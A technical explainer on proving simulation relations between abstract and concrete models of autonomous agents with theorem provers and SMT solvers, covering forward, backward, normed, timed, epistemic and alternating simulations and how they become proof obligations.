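# Using theorem provers to check simulation relations between abstract and concrete models of agents

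## Agents, models and what a simulation relation says

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that chooses its own next action, such as the planning software on a rover or a language model that calls other programs. Formal verification means proving mathematically that every possible run of a system has some property, for instance that a purchasing agent never overspends. Most agents' full code has too many states and too much data for such a proof, so engineers write a second, much simpler description, called the abstract model, and prove the property there. The detailed description is called the concrete model.

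This leaves a gap, because the proof is about the abstract model and the property matters for the agent. A simulation relation bridges it. The relation pairs concrete states with abstract states in such a way that the abstract model can match every step of the concrete one. Theorem provers, which are programs that find or check proofs, can establish that a proposed pairing really works. (The term goes back to Robin Milner's work on comparing programs in 1971. It has nothing to do with running a simulator.)

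What has been proved so far depends on the agent and the property. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents driven by large language models and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. Narrower properties can be proved. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) treats a conflict that arises when several such agents work on the same data at once. It proves that small abstract state machines exclude the conflict, and gives four further proofs that connect those machines to the procedures that enforce this exclusion at runtime. Those four proofs are the subject here.

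### Transition systems

Both models have to take the same mathematical form before anyone can compare them. This is usually a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of initial states, and a set of labelled steps between states. A run starts in an initial state and follows steps. A state is reachable if some run leads to it.

Take a purchasing agent with a budget. Its abstract model has three states, *funded*, *empty* and *overdrawn*, and it starts in *funded*. There are two labels, "buy" and "top up", with these steps:

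| From | "buy" leads to | "top up" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| *funded* | *funded* or *empty* | *funded* |
| *empty* | no step | *funded* |
| *overdrawn* | no step | any of the three |

The property to prove is that the agent is never in *overdrawn*. The proof is easy for this model, because the table shows that the only steps into *overdrawn* start in *overdrawn*, and the agent does not start there.

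The concrete model is closer to the code. Its state holds a whole-number balance $b$ and a log of every purchase so far. Initially $b = 100$ and the log is empty. The agent may buy at a price $p \geq 1$ whenever $p \leq b$, which reduces $b$ by $p$ and adds one line to the log. A top-up adds some amount $t \geq 1$ to $b$. Neither the balance nor the log has an upper limit, so this transition system has infinitely many states.

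### The definition

Let $C$ be the concrete model and $A$ the abstract one. A forward simulation from $C$ to $A$ is a relation $R$ between their states that meets two conditions:

1. For every initial state $c$ of $C$ there is an initial state $a$ of $A$ with $R(c, a)$.
2. Whenever $R(c, a)$ holds and $C$ has a step from $c$ to $c'$, then $A$ has a step with the same label from $a$ to some $a'$ with $R(c', a')$.

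For the purchasing agent, let $R$ pair positive balances with *funded*, zero with *empty* and negative balances with *overdrawn*, whatever the log contains. The first condition holds because 100 is positive. For the second, suppose the agent buys. Then $1 \leq p \leq b$, so $b$ was positive and the abstract state was *funded*. The new balance $b - p$ is positive or zero, and the table has a "buy" step from *funded* to the matching state in either case. Top-ups also satisfy the second condition, because a top-up from zero or above leaves the balance positive, and from *overdrawn* the table allows any outcome.

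Most published definitions are a little more generous on the abstract side. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, distinguish external actions from internal ones and let the abstract model answer one concrete step with a whole sequence of steps, provided the external actions agree. Ishibashi and Ogata (2026), in *Combining model checking with simulation-based techniques for protocol verification*, drop the labels altogether and allow zero or more abstract steps. Zero is useful in practice. If the agent wrote its log line in a separate step, the abstract model, which has no log, could simply stay where it is. (There are also backward simulations and several hybrids, which matter when the abstract model makes a choice earlier than the concrete one.)

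### Why the property carries over

A safety property has the form "nothing bad ever happens". In the simplest case, it requires a condition to hold in every reachable state. Here $P_A$ is the condition on abstract states ("not *overdrawn*") and $P_C$ is the condition on concrete states ("$b \geq 0$"). To link the two, we also require that $P_C(c)$ holds whenever $R(c, a)$ and $P_A(a)$ hold.

The argument is by induction along a run $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_n$ of the concrete model. By the first condition, $c_0$ has a partner $a_0$ that is an initial state of $A$ and therefore reachable. Suppose $c_i$ has a reachable partner $a_i$. The concrete step to $c_{i+1}$ has a matching abstract step from $a_i$ to some $a_{i+1}$ with $R(c_{i+1}, a_{i+1})$, so $a_{i+1}$ is also reachable. Every reachable concrete state therefore has a reachable abstract partner. $P_A$ holds at that partner because the abstract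 model has already been verified, so $P_C$ holds at the concrete state by the linking requirement. Ishibashi and Ogata state the result in essentially this form.

A simulation relation can be useless without the linking requirement, which is easy to skip because it looks like a formality. For example, the relation that pairs every balance, including negative ones, with *funded* meets both conditions of the definition, because *funded* has a "buy" step and a "top up" step back to itself. It would meet them even if the programmer had forgotten to compare the price with the balance. Only the third check reveals the problem, which is that being paired with *funded* no longer implies $b \geq 0$.

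The method is practical because each condition concerns a single state or a single step, not a whole run. The induction is done once and covers runs of any length. Lynch and Vaandrager leave out a known extension of backward simulations because it brings back reasoning about entire executions. Their soundness theorem for forward simulations shows that the abstract model can produce every sequence of external actions that the concrete model can produce. Rules about order, such as "no purchase before an approval", therefore carry over to the concrete model, as conditions on states do.

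Some properties of the abstract model do not carry over to the agent. An agent that never does anything has no steps to match, so any abstract model with a suitable initial state simulates it. "The agent eventually delivers the parcel" can therefore hold of the abstract model and fail for the agent. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) uses a message queue to illustrate a property that does carry over: if the abstract queue never exceeds its capacity, neither does the implementation. Secrecy is another exception, and for it the paper describes a stronger condition, under which every concrete step that lets an observer tell two states apart has an abstract step with the same effect.

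### Why a prover, and which kind

None of this would be necessary for a small concrete model, because a computer could visit every state. Model checkers explore the reachable states of a model, normally a finite one, and report any that violates the property. Sometimes they can check the agent's own program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes agents written in Gwendolen, a language for programs that reason with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It also describes AJPF, a model checker for Gwendolen that exhaustively checks the code the agent will later run. Where this works, the agent's decisions need no separate abstract model.

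Model checking no longer succeeds quickly once the model includes data. Ishibashi and Ogata tried it on the alternating bit protocol, which delivers messages in order over channels that lose and duplicate them. With message numbers up to 64 and a queue limit of 32, they gave up on direct model checking after an hour. They then model checked a simpler protocol, whose channels hold one message each, in under a second and showed that it simulates the original. The two remaining stages also took less than a second each. Their simulation relation requires the sender's and receiver's local data to match across the two protocols, but places no condition on the channels' contents.

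The speed comes from replacing concrete values with symbols. One symbolic queue represents all queues, so the work no longer grows with the queue limit. Ishibashi and Ogata did this with the symbolic commands of the rewriting tool Maude, and remark that most people establish simulation relations by theorem proving instead. One step of their verification is still bounded, because they checked the simple protocol only for message numbers up to 64.

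Enumeration is impossible when data is unbounded, so a theorem prover is useful there. Olaf Müller and Tobias Nipkow verified a version of the same protocol with channels of unlimited length, in a paper for the workshop volume of Engberg, Larsen and Skou (1995), *Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems*. They defined a function that collapses neighbouring identical messages into one and used the prover Isabelle to show that channels treated this way still allow everything the original channels do. In the collapsed system a channel never holds more than two different messages at a time, so a model checker could complete the verification. Müller and Nipkow inferred that the collapsed system is finite from the fact that the model checker terminated, rather than proving it separately.

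"Theorem prover" covers three sorts of program.

- An automated theorem prover takes axioms and a conjecture and searches for a proof without human help.
- An SMT solver is an automated prover for formulas that mix logic with theories such as arithmetic or arrays. As Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli (2026), in *The SMT-LIB Standard*, set out, it decides whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, whether some assignment of values makes it true. To prove a formula, the user submits its negation and hopes that nothing satisfies it.
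- A proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq checks a proof that comes from somewhere else. The proof's source may be a person, another prover or, increasingly, a language model. *RAIN* (2026) has language-model agents write Rocq proofs and accepts one only if Rocq does and the agent has left the theorem statement as it was.

Unlike a model checker, which goes through states, a theorem prover manipulates formulas that each describe a great many states at once, possibly infinitely many. The drawback is that a prover may fail to reach an answer.

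### Three verdicts

The conditions on $R$ turn into formulas, the proof obligations. For the purchasing agent, the obligation for "buy" from *funded* comes down to this:

$$b > 0 \;\wedge\; p \geq 1 \;\wedge\; p \leq b \;\Rightarrow\; b - p > 0 \;\vee\; b - p = 0$$

Each obligation receives one of three verdicts. It is proved if the prover has a proof, refuted if a counterexample exists, and unknown if the prover gave up or ran out of time. Tools use different terms for these verdicts, and the terms below for automated provers come from TPTP's *SZS Ontology*, a standard list of terms for prover results.

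| Verdict | SMT solver, on the negated obligation | Automated theorem prover |
|---|---|---|
| proved | unsat | Theorem |
| refuted | sat | CounterSatisfiable |
| unknown | unknown | GaveUp or Timeout |

In the middle column, "sat" means that the solver has found values that break the obligation, which can confuse newcomers because the word suggests success. Suppose the programmer wrote $p \leq b + 5$ instead of $p \leq b$. The solver returns "sat" and can supply values such as $b = 3$ and $p = 5$, which leave a balance of $-2$. The abstract model has no "buy" step from *funded* to *overdrawn*, so this relation fails, and the programmer can use the values to find the faulty line.

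An SMT solver tends to return "unknown" when obligations use more expressive logic. cvc5's *SMT Solver Outputs*, a tutorial for a widely used solver, names quantifiers ("for every entry in the log ...") as a typical trigger. It gives two general causes, a search procedure that is incomplete for that class of formulas or an exhausted resource limit. A proof assistant has no "unknown" result because it only accepts or rejects a proof, and to refute an obligation someone has to prove its negation.

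TPTP's list also includes ContradictoryAxioms, which means that the assumptions contradict each other. Such assumptions imply everything, including the obligation, so the proof is vacuous. An SMT solver returns the same "unsat" for a vacuous proof as for a non-vacuous one.

### The procedure in outline

The first step is to choose a relation, which takes some understanding of why the agent behaves well. In Event-B, a method for building systems by successive refinement, the relation is a "gluing invariant", a formula over the variables of both models. *Event-B Agent* (2026) uses a language model to propose candidate invariants. A poor guess does little harm as long as the prover checks all the conditions, including the link to the property.

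The next step is to state the obligations, typically one for the initial states and one for each action, plus the linking requirement. The alternating bit protocol has eight kinds of step, so Ishibashi and Ogata had eight groups of cases to work through. The prover then runs, and someone reads each verdict. If all obligations are proved, the property carries over. A refuted obligation may reveal a real fault in the agent, a step missing from the abstract model, or merely a starting state that the agent can never reach. An unknown verdict does not show whether the obligation holds.

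Depending on the diagnosis, the repair may be a change to the code or to the abstract model. If the abstract model changes, the original property needs to be verified again. Very often the repair is an additional invariant that rules out unreachable states. Lynch and Vaandrager observe that in actual verification work, people almost always prove a collection of invariants first and then use them in the step-by-step argument.

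The last step is to compare the concrete model with the running system, because the model is itself a description that rests on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) uses the term "model gap" for the difference between a model of the environment and the real world, and notes that a machine-checked proof does not close it. In its example, a database's specification never requires it to store what clients send, and the test values are so predictable that the omission can go unnoticed. Testing can narrow the gap. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has Lean models of Cedar, its language for access rules. It compares them with the production code by differential testing, which runs both on the same inputs and looks for differences in the results.

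## Choosing the relation to prove

A forward simulation was enough for the purchasing agent, as it is for many real systems. A different relation is needed when the abstract model makes a choice earlier than the agent does, or when the property concerns more than what happens in every run. Which relation to prove also depends on the prover, because some relations are far easier to check mechanically than others.

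### Functions and history variables

The easiest relation to check is an abstraction function, which maps each concrete state to exactly one abstract state. The prover can then compute the matching abstract state instead of searching for it. The purchasing agent's relation is an abstraction function because the balance alone determines whether the abstract state is *funded*, *empty* or *overdrawn*.

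A function is not enough if the abstract state holds information that the concrete state lacks. Suppose the abstract model also records whether the latest step was a purchase or a top-up. An agent with a balance of 45 and a single purchase of 60 in its log may have topped up by 5 either before or after the purchase. Both orders give the same concrete state but different abstract states. A relation can pair that concrete state with both abstract states, while a function can map it to only one.

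The alternative is to add a history variable to the concrete model. This variable records something about the past and never influences what the agent does. Here it would store the kind of the latest step, and the relation would become a function again. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a forward simulation exists exactly when some history variable makes an abstraction function possible. Their construction takes the pairs $(c, a)$ in the relation as the states of the enlarged model, and the function maps each pair to $a$. The choice between a simulation relation and a history variable is therefore a matter of convenience, and people who use provers often prefer the larger state and the simpler proof.

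### Steps that nobody observes

Agents do a lot of bookkeeping between the actions that matter, such as parsing a reply or updating a cache. Such steps are internal and carry the label $\tau$. A simulation is weak if, like Lynch and Vaandrager's, it compares only the external actions, so that the abstract model may add internal steps of its own and ignore the agent's. (Confusingly, they reserve the word "weak" for simulations that may assume invariants.)

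Stuttering is the same idea for models that label states instead of steps. A stuttering step leaves every observable fact unchanged, and the comparison ignores how many such steps occur in a row. Lynch and Vaandrager point out that the two treatments correspond, but warn that details can differ when adapting a proof method from one to the other.

### The same behaviours without a forward simulation

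Suppose an agent asks a supplier for a quote ($a$) and afterwards either accepts it ($b$) or declines it ($c$). The concrete model has one $a$-step, followed by the choice:

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a} s_1, \qquad s_1 \xrightarrow{b} s_2, \qquad s_1 \xrightarrow{c} s_3$$

The abstract model has two separate $a$-steps, one leading to acceptance and one to refusal:

$$t_0 \xrightarrow{a} t_1 \xrightarrow{b} t_3, \qquad t_0 \xrightarrow{a} t_2 \xrightarrow{c} t_4$$

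Both models can perform exactly the same sequences of actions, so every behaviour of the agent is a behaviour of the abstract model. But there is no forward simulation. After the $a$-step the agent is in $s_1$, which must be related to $t_1$ or $t_2$. No step from $t_1$ matches the agent's $c$-step, and no step from $t_2$ matches its $b$-step. The simulation fails because the decision is made at the time of the request in the abstract model, but only later in the agent.

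This cannot happen if the abstract model is deterministic, meaning that it has one initial state and that any sequence of external actions leads from a given state to at most one state. Lynch and Vaandrager show that forward simulation is then complete, so a forward simulation exists whenever every finite behaviour of the concrete model is a behaviour of the abstract one. The relation pairs a concrete state with the abstract state that the same sequence of actions reaches. Griffioen and Vaandrager write in *A Theory of Normed Simulations* that this explains why forward simulations work so often in practice, since specifications are often deterministic. Determinism is not necessary, though. In the purchasing agent's abstract model, "buy" leads from *funded* to either of two states, and a forward simulation still exists.

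If the abstract model can be changed, it is usually better to merge the two $a$-steps into one. The subset construction from automata theory does this for any model. Each state of the new model is the set of all states the old model could be in after a given sequence of actions. The new model is deterministic and has the same finite behaviours, but it may have many more states, and properties of individual states have to be restated as properties of sets.

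### Backward simulation and prophecy variables

Sometimes the abstract model is fixed, perhaps because it is a published specification. A backward simulation can then prove the claim that every concrete behaviour is an abstract one. It is a relation $R$ with these conditions:

1. Every concrete state has at least one partner.
2. Every partner of an initial concrete state is an initial abstract state.
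3. Whenever $C$ has a step from $c$ to $c'$ and $R(c', a')$ holds, there is an $a$ with $R(c, a)$ from which $A$ has a step with the same label to $a'$.

As before, the weak version allows a sequence of steps in place of the single abstract step. In the request example, a suitable relation pairs $s_0$ with $t_0$, $s_1$ with both $t_1$ and $t_2$, and each end state with the abstract end state reached by the same action. For the step $s_1 \xrightarrow{b} s_2$, the only partner of $s_2$ is $t_3$, which the abstract model reaches by a $b$-step from $t_1$, a partner of $s_1$. The $c$-step works in the same way through $t_2$, and $t_0$ has an $a$-step to each partner of $s_1$. A finite run of the agent is matched backwards from a partner of its last state, so whether the agent accepted is already known when choosing between $t_1$ and $t_2$.

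Infinite runs need more care, because they have no last state. Suppose an agent performs the action "work" forever. Its abstract model starts at any whole number, decreases by one with each "work" step, and stops at zero. If we pair every concrete state with every number, all three conditions hold, because every number is a permitted start and a "work" step from $n + 1$ reaches $n$. Every finite run of the agent therefore has a match in the abstract model. But the abstract model satisfies "the agent eventually stops", which is false of the agent. Lynch and Vaandrager exclude this case by requiring that each concrete state be paired with only finitely many abstract states. This requirement is unnecessary for safety properties, because a finite run is enough to violate one.

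A prophecy variable, which records a guess about the future, turns a backward simulation into an abstraction function, much as a history variable does for a forward simulation. In the example, the $a$-step would set the variable to "accept" or "decline", and each later step would be possible only if it agreed with the guess. State $s_1$ then maps to $t_1$ if the guess is "accept" and to $t_2$ if it is "decline". The variable can block individual steps, but it removes no behaviour overall, because the conditions on prophecy variables guarantee that every run of the agent has a guess that turns out to be right.

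Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport proved in 1991 that history and prophecy variables together are complete. In Lynch and Vaandrager's version of the theorem, if every finite behaviour of the concrete model is also a behaviour of the abstract one, adding a history variable and then a prophecy variable makes an abstraction function possible. For the theorem to cover infinite behaviours, the abstract model must have finitely many initial states, and there must be only finitely many states it could be in after any given finite sequence of external actions. The counterpart for relations is that there is always a third model, with a forward simulation from the concrete model to it and a backward simulation from it to the abstract model. The third model's states can be the finite sequences of external actions that the agent can perform, so that each state records all past external actions without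 fixing any future choices.

These results guarantee that a proof exists but give little help in finding it. Lynch and Vaandrager leave open whether the intermediate model can be expressed in the verification tool's language. They reported in 1995 that backward simulations had been used much less than forward ones. Invariants are also more awkward to use with backward simulations. When proving a forward simulation, one can assume known invariants of both models. Proving a backward simulation also requires showing that each abstract state found on the way back satisfies the abstract invariant.

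### Normed simulations

Even where a forward simulation exists, weak matching makes it harder to verify, because the prover has to find a sequence of abstract steps for one concrete step, and sequences are cumbersome to reason about in a theorem prover. Griffioen and Vaandrager note that several mechanised proofs avoided sequences by allowing at most one abstract step per concrete step. In a project that formalised the general definition, the user had to supply each matching sequence by hand.

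No algorithm can check weak simulations in general. Griffioen and Vaandrager show this with a concrete model that has two states and a single step, labelled "halt", and an abstract model that runs an arbitrary Turing machine. The abstract model takes one internal step for each step of the computation and a final "halt" step if the machine stops. The relation that pairs the models' initial states with each other and their final states with each other is a weak simulation exactly if the Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine. This holds even though each individual step of both models is easy to describe in a decidable logic.

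Their solution is to take the sequence apart. A normed forward simulation consists of a relation $R$ and a norm $n$, which assigns a value, typically a natural number, to each combination of a concrete step and an abstract state. Initial states must match as usual. For each concrete step $c \xrightarrow{\ell} c'$ and each partner $a$ of $c$, one of these must hold:

- The step is internal, and $a$ is also a partner of $c'$. The abstract model does nothing.
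- The abstract model has a step $a \xrightarrow{\ell} a'$ to a partner $a'$ of $c'$.
- The abstract model has an internal step $a \xrightarrow{\tau} a'$ to another partner $a'$ of $c$, and the norm decreases: $n(c \xrightarrow{\ell} c', a') < n(c \xrightarrow{\ell} c', a)$.

In the last case, the concrete step is still unmatched, but the abstract model is closer to matching it. A natural number can decrease only finitely often, so a match must eventually occur. The prover checks at most one abstract step at a time.

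Griffioen and Vaandrager use a message queue as an example. The concrete model has one queue, and the abstract model has two in series, with an internal step that moves a message from the first to the second. The relation requires the concrete queue to equal the second abstract queue followed by the first. If the concrete model delivers a message while the second abstract queue is empty, the abstract model must move a message before it can deliver one. A norm that is 1 when the second queue is empty and the first is not, and 0 otherwise, covers this case. Like this one, most norms in practice depend only on the abstract state. In some models the norm must also depend on the concrete step. For example, if the abstract model can switch back and forth between a state that offers $a$ and a state that offers $b$, the norm must depend on which action the concrete model takes, because moving towards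 one means moving away from the other.

An algorithm can decide whether a given relation and norm form a normed forward simulation under certain assumptions. The formulas that describe both models, the relation and the norm must belong to a logic in which validity is decidable. The abstract model must have finitely many initial states and, for any state and any values of an action's parameters, finitely many possible steps, all listed explicitly. "There exists a matching step" then becomes a finite "or" over the list, which removes the existential quantifier. Most specifications meet these conditions. Griffioen and Vaandrager mention an exception, a channel that may lose an arbitrary subset of its messages in a crash. They found no comparable restriction for normed backward simulations, where the requirement that every concrete state have a partner keeps its existential quantifier. The algorithm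 only checks a relation, so someone still has to find one.

Normed simulations are somewhat stricter than weak ones. While the abstract model takes internal steps, each state it passes through must be related to the same concrete state. Suppose the agent can do $a$ or $b$, and the abstract model can do $b$ only after an internal step that rules out $a$. The state after that step cannot be related to the agent's current state, because $a$ is no longer possible from it. A weak simulation allows this because it can match $b$ with the internal step and the $b$-step together.

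The stricter condition also ensures that "until" properties carry over to the concrete model. A weak simulation may match one concrete step with a sequence that passes through an abstract state unlike any state of the agent, and an "until" property might be true only because of that state. Normed simulations exclude such matches. Little generality is lost, because normed forward simulation is still complete for deterministic abstract models, and normed forward and backward simulations together are complete for finite behaviours in general. Griffioen and Vaandrager came up with the idea while using the prover PVS to verify how devices on a FireWire connection elect a leader.

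### Properties of all runs

The logic ACTL* covers most of what people want to prove about every run of an agent. Its formulas combine facts about single states with "and", "or", "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". The only quantifier over runs is "for all runs", and "not" applies only to basic facts. Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, use the standard theorem that, under forward simulation, the concrete model satisfies every ACTL* formula that the abstract model satisfies.

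Their definition requires related states to agree on every basic fact that the formula mentions. This is stronger than the linking requirement for the purchasing agent, where "not *overdrawn*" only had to imply $b \geq 0$. ACTL* formulas can contain both facts and their negations, so the agreement has to hold in both directions.

The other detail concerns "eventually". The idle agent that never delivers its parcel was a problem because it had no steps to match. Jamroga and Kim solve this by giving every state without outgoing steps a step to itself, so the abstract model has to match idling. If every abstract run delivers the parcel, none can match endless idling, and the check fails as it should. Weak simulation loses this protection because it lets an agent take internal steps forever while the abstract model stays where it is. Anyone who needs both weak matching and "eventually" has to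 prove separately that the agent cannot do this, for instance by finding a number that every skipped step reduces. Weak simulation does not preserve "next" at all, because it allows steps to be skipped.

Backward simulation does not transfer all of ACTL*, because it preserves sequences of actions but not the points at which choices are made. For example, the ACTL* property "after the request, the agent is either certain to accept or certain to decline" is true of the abstract model with two $a$-steps but false of the agent, which still has both options open. Backward simulation is therefore too weak for properties of this kind, even though the two models have the same behaviours.

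Jamroga and Kim also show how to obtain a relation without a new proof for each system. They build the abstract model by deleting variables from the concrete one, and relate two states if they agree on the remaining variables. A single theorem covers every such deletion, provided all variables have finite domains. They tried this on a model of postal voting, checking that the authority never counts more votes than it sent out packages. With six voters and two candidates, deleting variables reduced the model from 34 million states to about 207,000, and checking time from 170 seconds to about 2. For an agent with unbounded data, the same relation is a natural first candidate to try with a theorem prover.

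### Deadlines

Ordinary simulation does not track how much time passes, so "the refund arrives within five days" may hold in the abstract model but fail for the agent. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the method to models with real-valued clocks. A state in these models includes the current clock values, and time passes in separate delay steps. A timed simulation is a forward simulation in which related states have equal clock values. The abstract model must therefore match each delay with one of the same length, so total waiting times agree along the whole run. Kim and colleagues prove that timed simulation transfers TACTL* properties from the abstract model to the agent. TACTL* is a version of ACTL* with time limits on its operators and no "next" operator.

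Requiring equal clocks is restrictive, because the abstract model can drop ordinary variables but has to keep its clocks. (Exact equality is often unachievable for physical quantities such as position, and approximate simulation allows a bounded error instead.) Kim and colleagues tested the method on a voting system modelled on Estonia's, with a fixed time window for each way of voting and a coercer who punishes voters. They checked whether a voter could disobey an order to abstain and still escape punishment. With four voters and three candidates, deleting one set of variables left the number of states at 79 million, while deleting another reduced it to 400,000 and cut the checking time from 369 seconds to 5.

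Kim and colleagues explain that deleting variables helps if the property does not depend on them and they are largely independent of the variables that stay. They see no easy way to select such variables automatically and recommend asking someone who knows the system.

### What the agent can do

Forward simulation does not transfer claims that some run exists, such as "the agent can reach the charging station", because the abstract model may have runs that the agent does not. Suppose the purchasing agent's shop sells nothing for more than 10. This only removes steps from the concrete model, so the simulation relation still works. But the abstract model still has a "buy" step from *funded* to *empty*, which implies that the agent can spend all its money in one purchase, and an agent with a balance of 100 cannot do that.

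Claims of this kind need a simulation in the opposite direction, in which every abstract step has a concrete counterpart. Jamroga and Kim call such a model a must-abstraction, in contrast to a may-abstraction, which allows at least everything the agent can do. If a must-abstraction has a run to the charging station, so does the agent. Good must-abstractions are hard to get by deleting variables. Kim and colleagues consider must-abstractions made this way of little practical use, because their method can keep at most one combination of values for the deleted variables at each point in the program.

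A bisimulation is a single relation that is a simulation in both directions. It transfers properties that use "for all runs" and "for some run" in any combination, such as "whatever happens, the agent can still get back to the charging station". Two separate simulations that use different relations, one in each direction, do not guarantee this for properties that mix "for all" and "for some". When verification fails, a bisimulation also ensures that a violation in the abstract model is a real violation in the agent.

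Few useful abstractions are bisimulations. The purchasing agent's abstraction is not one, because any purchase at a balance of 1 empties the account, so the concrete model cannot match the abstract "buy" step from *funded* to *funded*. A bisimulation lets the abstract model omit only details that never affect what can happen next. A history variable is such a detail, and Lynch and Vaandrager observe that adding one always gives a bisimulation. Formal theories of action also use bisimulation to link a coarse description of an agent's actions with a detailed one.

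### What the agent knows

Many properties of agents in groups concern information. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (Koleini, Ritter and Ryan, 2013) describes a conference system that shows every committee member how many papers each reviewer has. Alice, a committee member, can also see which papers a given reviewer has, except for her own paper. If the system shows seven papers for Bob and she can see only six, she knows that Bob is reviewing hers, even though she was never given permission to read that fact.

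In the formal model, each agent has a local state that contains the information it can access directly. Two reachable global states are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state that it cannot distinguish from the actual one.

Koleini and colleagues add one condition to forward simulation so that statements about knowledge transfer. If $R(c, a)$ holds and agent $i$ cannot distinguish $c$ from $d$, then there must be an abstract state $e$ with $R(d, e)$ that $i$ cannot distinguish from $a$. The proof treats indistinguishability as another kind of step. If the agent knows a fact at $a$, the fact holds at every such $e$ and therefore at every such $d$, so the agent knows it at $c$. Deleting variables satisfies the condition because local states that agree on all variables still agree after some are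 deleted.

The condition covers claims that an agent knows something, but not claims that an agent does not know something, which is what privacy properties usually assert. An abstract model tends to represent agents as knowing less than they do, because it adds states that they cannot distinguish from the actual one. If the abstract model left out the paper counts, it would not represent Alice's discovery, and "Alice does not know her reviewer" would be true in it. To transfer such claims, the condition on indistinguishable states must also hold from the abstract to the concrete model. Koleini and colleagues instead handle some of these properties with an interactive procedure in which the user helps refine the abstract model.

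### What the agent can bring about

A claim that an agent can achieve something whatever the others do is stronger than a claim that some run achieves it. It means that the agent has a strategy, a rule for choosing its actions, that succeeds against every possible reaction. Ordinary simulation cannot settle this, because it does not record who makes each choice. In the purchasing agent's abstract model, a "buy" step from *funded* may end in *funded* or in *empty*. The simulation relation is the same whether the agent or the shop chooses the price, even though the agent can make sure that some money is left if it chooses and may not be able to if the shop does.

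Alternating simulation, which Rajeev Alur and colleagues introduced in 1998, keeps the choices apart. To carry a strategy from the abstract model to the concrete one, related states $c$ and $a$ must satisfy a condition with four quantifiers:

- for every action of the agent at $a$,
- there is an action of the agent at $c$ such that,
- for every reaction of the others at $c$,
- there is a reaction of the others at $a$ that leads to related states.

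The agent must be able to copy each abstract action in the concrete model, and the abstract strategy must cover every concrete reaction by the other agents. These conditions assume that the agent can see the whole state. An agent with partial information requires further conditions, because it must choose the same action in states it cannot distinguish.

*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) instead puts both approximations into one model. It contains "must" actions, which the agent certainly has, and "may" actions, which it possibly has. The steps that follow from actions come in the same two kinds. In this model, the claim "the agent has a strategy for $\varphi$" is true if some strategy made only of must-actions achieves $\varphi$ in every run that may occur. It is false if $\varphi$ is false under every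 strategy made of may-actions. Otherwise it is undefined.

Belardinelli and colleagues prove that any formula that is true or false in the abstract model has the same value in the original model. If the value is undefined, the abstract model is too coarse to decide the formula. Their result holds for Strategy Logic, which can express complex claims such as the existence of a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. In their scheduling example, the abstraction made the model much smaller, which let them verify cases that existing tools could not handle.

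### From property to relation

In the table, "forward simulation" means a simulation from the concrete to the abstract model whose related states agree on the facts in question.

| Property wanted | Relation needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing bad ever happens; actions occur in the right order | Forward simulation, weak or normed if there are internal steps |
| The same, but the abstract model fixes a choice earlier than the agent | Backward simulation or a prophecy variable |
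| Something good eventually happens in every run | Forward simulation, with proof that the agent cannot idle or take skipped steps forever |
| Any ACTL* formula, including "next" | Forward simulation with exactly one abstract step for each concrete step |
| Something happens before a deadline | Timed simulation |
| The agent can reach a state in some run | Simulation from the abstract to the concrete model |
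| "For all runs" and "for some run" mixed | Bisimulation |
| An agent knows a fact | Forward simulation with the condition on indistinguishable states |
| An agent does not know a fact | Bisimulation with that condition in both directions |
| An agent can achieve a goal whatever the others do | Alternating simulation or three-valued abstraction |

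## Writing the relation as proof obligations

A prover accepts only formulas, so the definition of a simulation has to become a list of them.

### One formula for each action

An action becomes a formula about two states. By convention, plain names stand for values before the step and primed names for values after it, so a purchase at price $p$ is $p \geq 1 \wedge p \leq b \wedge b' = b - p$. The formula also needs an equation for each variable that stays the same. Without it, that variable's new value can be anything, and the proof has to cover steps that the agent cannot take. Event-B adds these equations automatically, as Abrial, Butler and colleagues explain in *An open extensible tool environment for Event-B*.

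Let $C_\ell(c, c')$ be the formula for the concrete action with label $\ell$, and $A_\ell(a, a')$ the formula for its abstract counterpart. The two conditions of a forward simulation then read:

$$\forall c.\; \mathit{Init}_C(c) \Rightarrow \exists a.\; \mathit{Init}_A(a) \wedge R(c, a)$$

$$\forall c, a, c'.\; R(c, a) \wedge C_\ell(c, c') \Rightarrow \exists a'.\; A_\ell(a, a') \wedge R(c', a')$$

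The second formula has one copy for each action, so a model with three actions has four obligations, plus the linking requirement.

Action parameters range over all values, including ones the programmer never considered. Seiter, Wille and colleagues give the example of a prepaid phone in *Automatic Refinement Checking for Formal System Models*. In the abstract model, "charge" must increase the credit. The refined version adds an amount $cr$, and nothing prevents $cr$ from being zero or negative. The obligation therefore fails until the designer adds the condition $cr > 0$.

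Sometimes such a condition is the caller's responsibility. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor...* (2026) uses a framework with one obligation for each operation that other modules can call. The basic form of this obligation allows no assumptions about the operation's arguments. The paper allows them by adding a value to the abstract states, which generalises an earlier flag for undefined behaviour.

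### Why "there exists" is hard

A prover can prove something about all concrete states by reasoning about one arbitrary state, but to prove that an abstract step exists, it usually has to produce one. Finding one is easy for the purchasing agent, which has only three abstract states to try. If the abstract state contains a queue or a log, there are infinitely many candidates, and the right one may not appear in the formula.

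An SMT solver has the same difficulty in another form. It proves the obligation by refuting its negation, which turns "some abstract step works" into "no abstract step works", a statement about every possible $a'$. To refute that statement, the solver must find an $a'$ that does work. Solvers choose which values to try heuristically, and *Event-B Agent* reports that this often fails in Event-B proofs. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (2019), which checks simulation-like relations between a program and its compiled version, also describes the alternation of "for all" and "there exists" as hard for SMT solvers.

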